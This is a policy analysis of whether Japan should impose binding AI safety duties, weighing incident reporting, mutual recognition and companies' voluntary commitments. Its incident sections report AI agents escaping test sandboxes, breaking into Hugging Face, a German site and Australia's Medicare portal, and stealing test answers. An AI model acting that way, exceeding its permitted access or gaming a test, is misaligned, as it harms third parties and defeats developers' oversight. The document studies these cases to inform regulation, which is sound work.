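Money may be a bigger problem than the number of posts. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* describes a Japanese budget that gives ¥1.1 billion to AI governance and more than ¥387.3 billion to a foundation model for robots and other physical machines, though building a model costs more than supervising one. If a specialist costs ¥15 million a year including overheads, ¥1.1 billion would pay for about 73, while 200 would cost ¥3 billion before any spending on computing time. Japan AISI may, however, have other sources of money.

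UK AISI has experienced testers but depends on companies for access to models before release. The EU AI Office can demand access, but its staff also help promote AI research and supervise other parts of the EU's AI Act. Japan should try to obtain both expertise and access. If it had to choose, it would do better to hire testers first, because they could start work on public services immediately, while a legal right to examine weights would be of little use to officials without the expertise to do so.

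### One test for several countries

Anthropic Japan has proposed that companies do one evaluation and write one report that every country accepts. This would suit Japan too, because a foreign company has less reason to withdraw from Japan if it can reuse its existing work. The official summary of the AI Strategy Council's interim report lists international consistency and interoperability among its aims.

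Governments could agree on a common reporting form, accept another country's test results, or go further and accept its decision that a model is safe. A common form is easy to adopt, and the Hiroshima AI Process already provides many of the questions. But each country would still have to decide how to make companies answer them, as Tonomura and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Counting a Hiroshima report towards a Japanese duty would save paperwork but wouldn't make the report more reliable, because the OECD doesn't verify what companies write.

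Japan and the EU have accepted each other's test results for some products since 2002, when an agreement on mutual recognition took effect. A recognised laboratory on either side can certify certain radio equipment against the other side's rules, so neither has to adopt the other's standards. An American auditor could similarly check an American developer against Japan's guidelines, but only if Japan trusted the auditor and could withdraw recognition after a bad audit.

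Japan would still have to run some tests itself. A model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in Japanese, because developers often have less safety training data in languages other than English. An American evaluation also might not cover the software that Japanese hospitals use. Japan AISI should repeat a few of the most important tests even when it accepts the rest, because if every government relied on the same test of biological hazards, one mistake in it could mislead them all.

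Japan should be slower to accept another government's decision that a model is safe, because that government may be protecting a leading domestic company or may tolerate more risk. It would be simpler to start with incident reports. California's law allows officials to share these reports with state and federal bodies, but does not list foreign governments. Japan could require covered providers to send it a same-day copy of any incident report they file elsewhere if the incident might affect people in Japan. Companies would have almost nothing extra to write, and Japanese officials would no longer have to rely on a later and less complete account than American officials receive.

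## Do binding duties do more good than voluntary commitments?

The case for binding law rests on four premises: frontier models could plausibly cause severe harm, developers know more about the danger than governments do, competition rewards companies for cutting safety work, and a company can withdraw a promise once keeping it becomes a burden. Events in 2026 strongly supported the premises about knowledge and promises, but support for the other two was more mixed. Even if all four are true, a weak law may do no more good than a promise. California's law did very little when OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026.

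Comparing regulated developers with unregulated ones cannot yet show whether binding duties do more good than voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found little evidence on the strengths of either approach because most of the policies were so recent. Their paper appeared a year before the European Commission could fine a model developer.

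### Is severe harm plausible?

In August 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, the strict bill he later vetoed, and called its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that people had sometimes dismissed earlier examples of cheating models as contrived. This time the cheating harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

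The hack is strong evidence that a frontier model can escape its developer's control and break into someone else's computers. But it injured nobody, and stealing the answers to a test does not show that a model could shut down a country's hospitals. The incidents of 2026 provide no evidence about the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the duty. Filing a short notice after a break-in takes so little effort that a modest chance of learning something useful justifies requiring it. A ban on releasing a model could deprive millions of people of a good tool, so legislators need much better evidence of danger before they impose one.

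### Who told the public?

In 2026, several developers' agents entered outside systems without permission. How these incidents became public is a fair test of whether developers withhold important knowledge.

| Systems entered | When | First public disclosure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A German website, by OpenAI's agents | May | September | Reuters |
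| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | July | 16 July | Hugging Face |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the date for Anthropic, and Mission Local describes the German case. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta also disclosed a breakout that summer. In all three OpenAI cases, someone other than OpenAI told the public first.

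OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which the law arguably did not require, and for letting two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, despite acknowledging that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The public therefore got a good account of what the agents did but learned much less about whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

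California already had a reporting duty, but an official from the state's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". If the law had covered any loss of control over a model, even one that injured no one, OpenAI might have had to report what it noticed in May, and officials could have asked questions two months before the attack on Hugging Face. That assumes the company understood in May what it was seeing, which is uncertain.

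Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. OpenAI could have disputed this, because SB 1047 counted only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill's yearly audits might have been more useful, because the developer would have had to use an outside auditor.

There may be other incidents that nobody outside the companies knows about. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral does not show that their models have behaved better. When disclosure is voluntary, the companies that report incidents attract the investigations and bad headlines. Requiring all companies to report would remove that disadvantage.

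### Eighty-four days

The Medicare case is the closest example of what a government loses when it has no right to be told about incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister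 says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the break-in to the email. About 55 of them passed before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident, and 29 passed afterwards. Under a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, the agency would have heard by about 15 August, nearly four weeks sooner. Only a duty to monitor models during training and testing could have shortened the first 55 days, because a reporting duty applies only after discovery.

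Australian officials also needed more than a notice. They were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI offered that briefing voluntarily, but a less cooperative company might not have, so a power to demand details matters as much as the deadline for notice.

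OpenAI had meanwhile written its own rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It published them on 16 September along with six reports, none of which mentioned Medicare. According to Tom's Hardware, the rules put incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying a public announcement makes sense while other attackers could still exploit a flaw, but that is no reason to delay telling the portal's owner, who has to fix it.

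A legal duty does not guarantee speed either. Australian law requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal data, but iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that an official audit found Services Australia had reported 117 of 165 breaches at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI, which had no comparable AI reporting duty, told Services Australia in about 29 days. The comparison is rough because the agency's breaches mostly involved customers whom impostors had tricked, but a legal deadline still needs enforcement.

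Japan's planned amendment might not have helped if the agent had entered a Japanese ministry's portal instead, because the outline regulates services and OpenAI was testing the agent internally. Japan could close this gap by also requiring covered providers to report incidents caused by their unreleased models.

### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers separately looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 initial scores, and the team discussed every disagreement.

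| Company or group | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all sixteen | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The lowest average for any commitment was 17%, for the security of model weights. Eleven companies had published nothing that earned a point on this. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual company scores it reports are too low for that.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

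A company can score zero in this study without breaking a promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had promised to publish information about their models' abilities and limits, but not about their defences against theft, which a sensible company might keep secret. Other scores are too generous. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound received full marks.

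The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies kept their promises, but it does little to show that companies ignored them. It also cannot show what the promises changed, since OpenAI might have red-teamed its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and regular public reports, which would improve a voluntary scheme without a statute, although a company could still refuse to report.

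### Promises that companies can rewrite

By 2025, twelve developers had put their promises into safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these documents against 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Low scores are not surprising, because nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers were well short of what some competitor had already agreed to do.

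Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used wording such as "may consider" for the most important actions, including pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and no one can show that a company exceeded a limit it never stated.

Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. Anthropic's framework, for example, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

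A decent argument for Anthropic's change to its pledge is that if the most careful developer stops and its rivals continue, less careful companies may end up building the most advanced models. But customers, employees and governments had relied on the old pledge and had no way to enforce it.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of frameworks at seven companies to measure how common such changes are. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230, or 75%, became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. With these additions included, the 230 make up slightly less than half of all the changes.

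More worryingly, Zhu found that when companies published an explanation of a revision, readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from it. The share was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. Anthropic explained why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally, but its explanation did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0.

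These numbers should be read with some caution because Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the documents independently. The share of unidentified changes also falls from 64% to 30% under a more lenient standard that gives companies credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment that changed.

A binding law, SB 53, was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but it lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Zhu found no drop in unexplained changes after the law took effect, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's influence. Companies can easily withdraw promises, which is a strong argument for a law that sets minimum precautions but a much weaker one for a law that enforces a company's latest version of its own framework.

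### Holding a company to its own words

A dispute in February 2026 showed another weakness of laws that hold developers to promises they wrote themselves. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as a high cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by skipping safeguards the framework required for such models.

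OpenAI denied this, arguing that the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

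Under a purely voluntary framework, OpenAI could have ignored the complaint with few consequences. SB 53 at least gave it a reason to defend its interpretation of the disputed sentence in public. But OpenAI had written that sentence, chosen the tests and judged the results. A court would have to decide what the company had meant, although the public mainly needs to know whether the model was safe to release.

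### Does competition reward cutting corners?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition erodes voluntary commitments because safety work costs money and a rival can save by doing less of it. When one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is.

Anthropic's new condition for pausing depends on its lead over competitors, which is direct evidence that competition affects voluntary commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that several other companies also measured risk relative to their rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety, concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED.

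Some evidence suggests that developers can also act without a binding duty. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, a more capable model, until it had stronger security controls. No California AI statute required the pause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that better safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI acted after a public scandal, so its conduct is weak evidence of what a developer would do without public scrutiny.

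Companies could also agree among themselves not to undercut one another on safety. In September 2026, three legislators who had worked on AI bills in California, New York and Illinois asked the leading developers for an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. Companies can sign a pact much faster than parliaments can pass a law, but any company could leave it as easily as Anthropic dropped its pledge.

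### Rules that age and duties that backfire

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but its list of reportable incidents did not cover the most serious incident anyone had disclosed by July. Opponents of regulation can fairly say that legislators do not know which dangers to write into a statute. The omission also shows why a statute should make its list easy to revise. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency limited power to change what companies must report, so that it can add a new kind of incident, or drop one that is no longer informative, without waiting for the legislature.

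Reporting rules can also discourage the work they are supposed to reveal. BSA, the software trade association, warned Japan's ruling party in 2024 that a duty to publish audit results might deter companies from examining themselves rigorously. Arnold and Llerena, on the other side of the debate, similarly warn that a company that has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment can avoid the duty by not carrying one out. They propose requiring a minimum assessment, so that a company that looks for problems is no worse off than one that doesn't. Keeping the results confidential would address much of BSA's concern.

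### What the rules cost

OpenAI has said that its stronger safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and meaningful amounts of computation. A responsible developer would bear most of these costs without a law, because safety itself requires them. Regulation adds the work of proving to officials that the developer has put the safeguards in place.

The European Commission estimated some of that extra cost when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. For an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. This was a forecast by the institution that wanted the law, and it concerned products such as hiring software. It is little help in estimating costs for a developer that spends hundreds of millions on a training run, for whom the paperwork should be a much smaller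 share of spending.

The best evidence on the measured effects of binding duties comes from the GDPR, the European privacy law that took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of those apps may have been abusing people's data, so not every disappearance was necessarily a loss. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that shortly after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies and the market for those companies' services became 17% more concentrated.

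The second result supports a common objection to AI regulation, that small companies can't afford the lawyers that large ones can. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules OpenAI wants could become a "moat" against newer competitors. OpenAI made much the same point in 2025, while arguing for fewer state rules.

The GDPR is an imperfect guide because it applies to small app makers as well as Google. Most of SB 53's duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so a startup with twenty employees would be exempt from them. The objection becomes much stronger if legislators lower the threshold, or if a large company refuses to buy from developers that have not passed an expensive audit.

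### Late arrivals in Europe

European users have had to wait for some AI products. Google released its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, while the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple began offering Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the US in October 2024 and to most European iPhone owners five months later. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

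Neither delay came from a duty to test a model for severe risks, but both show that a company unsure about the rules will keep a product out of a rich market of 450 million people. Japan has barely a quarter as many people. A Japanese law would be most likely to cause delays if it required separate tests or approval before release. The 2026 outline has no approval step, and the government has promised to align its rules with those of other countries. Long delays therefore seem unlikely unless the guidelines contain unusual demands.

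### The American objection

In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. Japan's amendment would probably cover mostly American services, and Japan sells many cars to the United States. A tariff on those cars could cost far more than any fine Japan might collect from OpenAI.

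Japan can reduce this risk by applying the same rules to Chinese and Japanese services and by asking for documents that American companies already produce. Copying California's rules would not fully protect Japan, since Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both support some mandatory rules, so an American official would find it awkward to object on their behalf.

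### Can Japan leave it to Brussels and Sacramento?

Japan may not need its own law if other governments are already making the same models safer. OpenAI does not train a separate model for Japan, so if it removes a dangerous ability from a model to satisfy the EU's AI Office, Japanese users are safer too, at no expense to Japan. People in Japan can also read the safety framework that California requires a company to publish.

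Japan could receive some of the confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share it with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Negotiating such an agreement might be quicker than passing a law, and fewer people in Washington would object.

Other jurisdictions' rules don't give Japan authority over developers. The AI Office has no reason to order a filter that blocks dangerous requests in Japanese, or to ask how criminals attacked a hospital in Nagoya. A developer that sells in Japan but avoids Europe and California would have no obligations to those regulators. California's incident reports are confidential, so Japanese officials couldn't simply ask for them. Relying on foreign rules would therefore do a good deal to make the models safer, but much less to help the Japanese government in an emergency.

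The 2024 draft warned that a company in trouble would respond to regulators with legal powers before it responded to Japan. The Medicare case partly fits this warning. Australia had no AI law that required a report, and it waited weeks for one after OpenAI knew about the portal. But there is no evidence that OpenAI told American or European regulators any earlier. Japan's experience is somewhat stronger evidence, since 日本時事新聞 reports that some companies refused to cooperate with the state's inquiries under the AI Promotion Act.

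### Who wants what

OpenAI has changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to secure them better. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company would support mandatory breach reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

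The new position suits OpenAI's interests. The company has already paid for much of the monitoring that it wants the law to require, and its rivals may not have. Supporting regulation may also help OpenAI while it faces investigations. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and monitoring is the duty that might have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident.

Anthropic's request for binding rules in Japan has a similar commercial logic, because a law would also bind the rivals whose progress Anthropic now cites as a reason not to pause. Google opposes duties that apply before launch, which could delay each of the many products it puts AI into.

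Business groups in Japan are more sceptical of binding duties. In June 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy asked the government to keep basing its policy on self-regulation under guidelines. It feared that companies would become too cautious if the rules changed while they were developing a product. It also wanted companies that follow the guidelines to bear less liability, since otherwise they have little incentive to follow them. Reducing liability would make voluntary guidelines more effective, but if officials wrote the guidelines too loosely, patients harmed in an attack on a hospital might lose compensation.

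Researchers who have studied voluntary commitments mostly want outsiders to be able to check them, but they differ on how much law that requires. Wang and colleagues would improve voluntary schemes, while Zhu would require developers to list every material change to a framework. Arnold and Llerena would require reports before anyone is hurt and give officials the power to investigate. American politicians disagree about who should write the rules. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna said he would prefer a federal regulator.

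The public is warier of AI than the companies are. Most Japanese respondents to the KPMG survey wanted AI regulated. In an Australian poll from August 2026, reported by The Straits Times, 44% of people saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. At the time, OpenAI already knew about the Medicare portal, but the Australian government did not.
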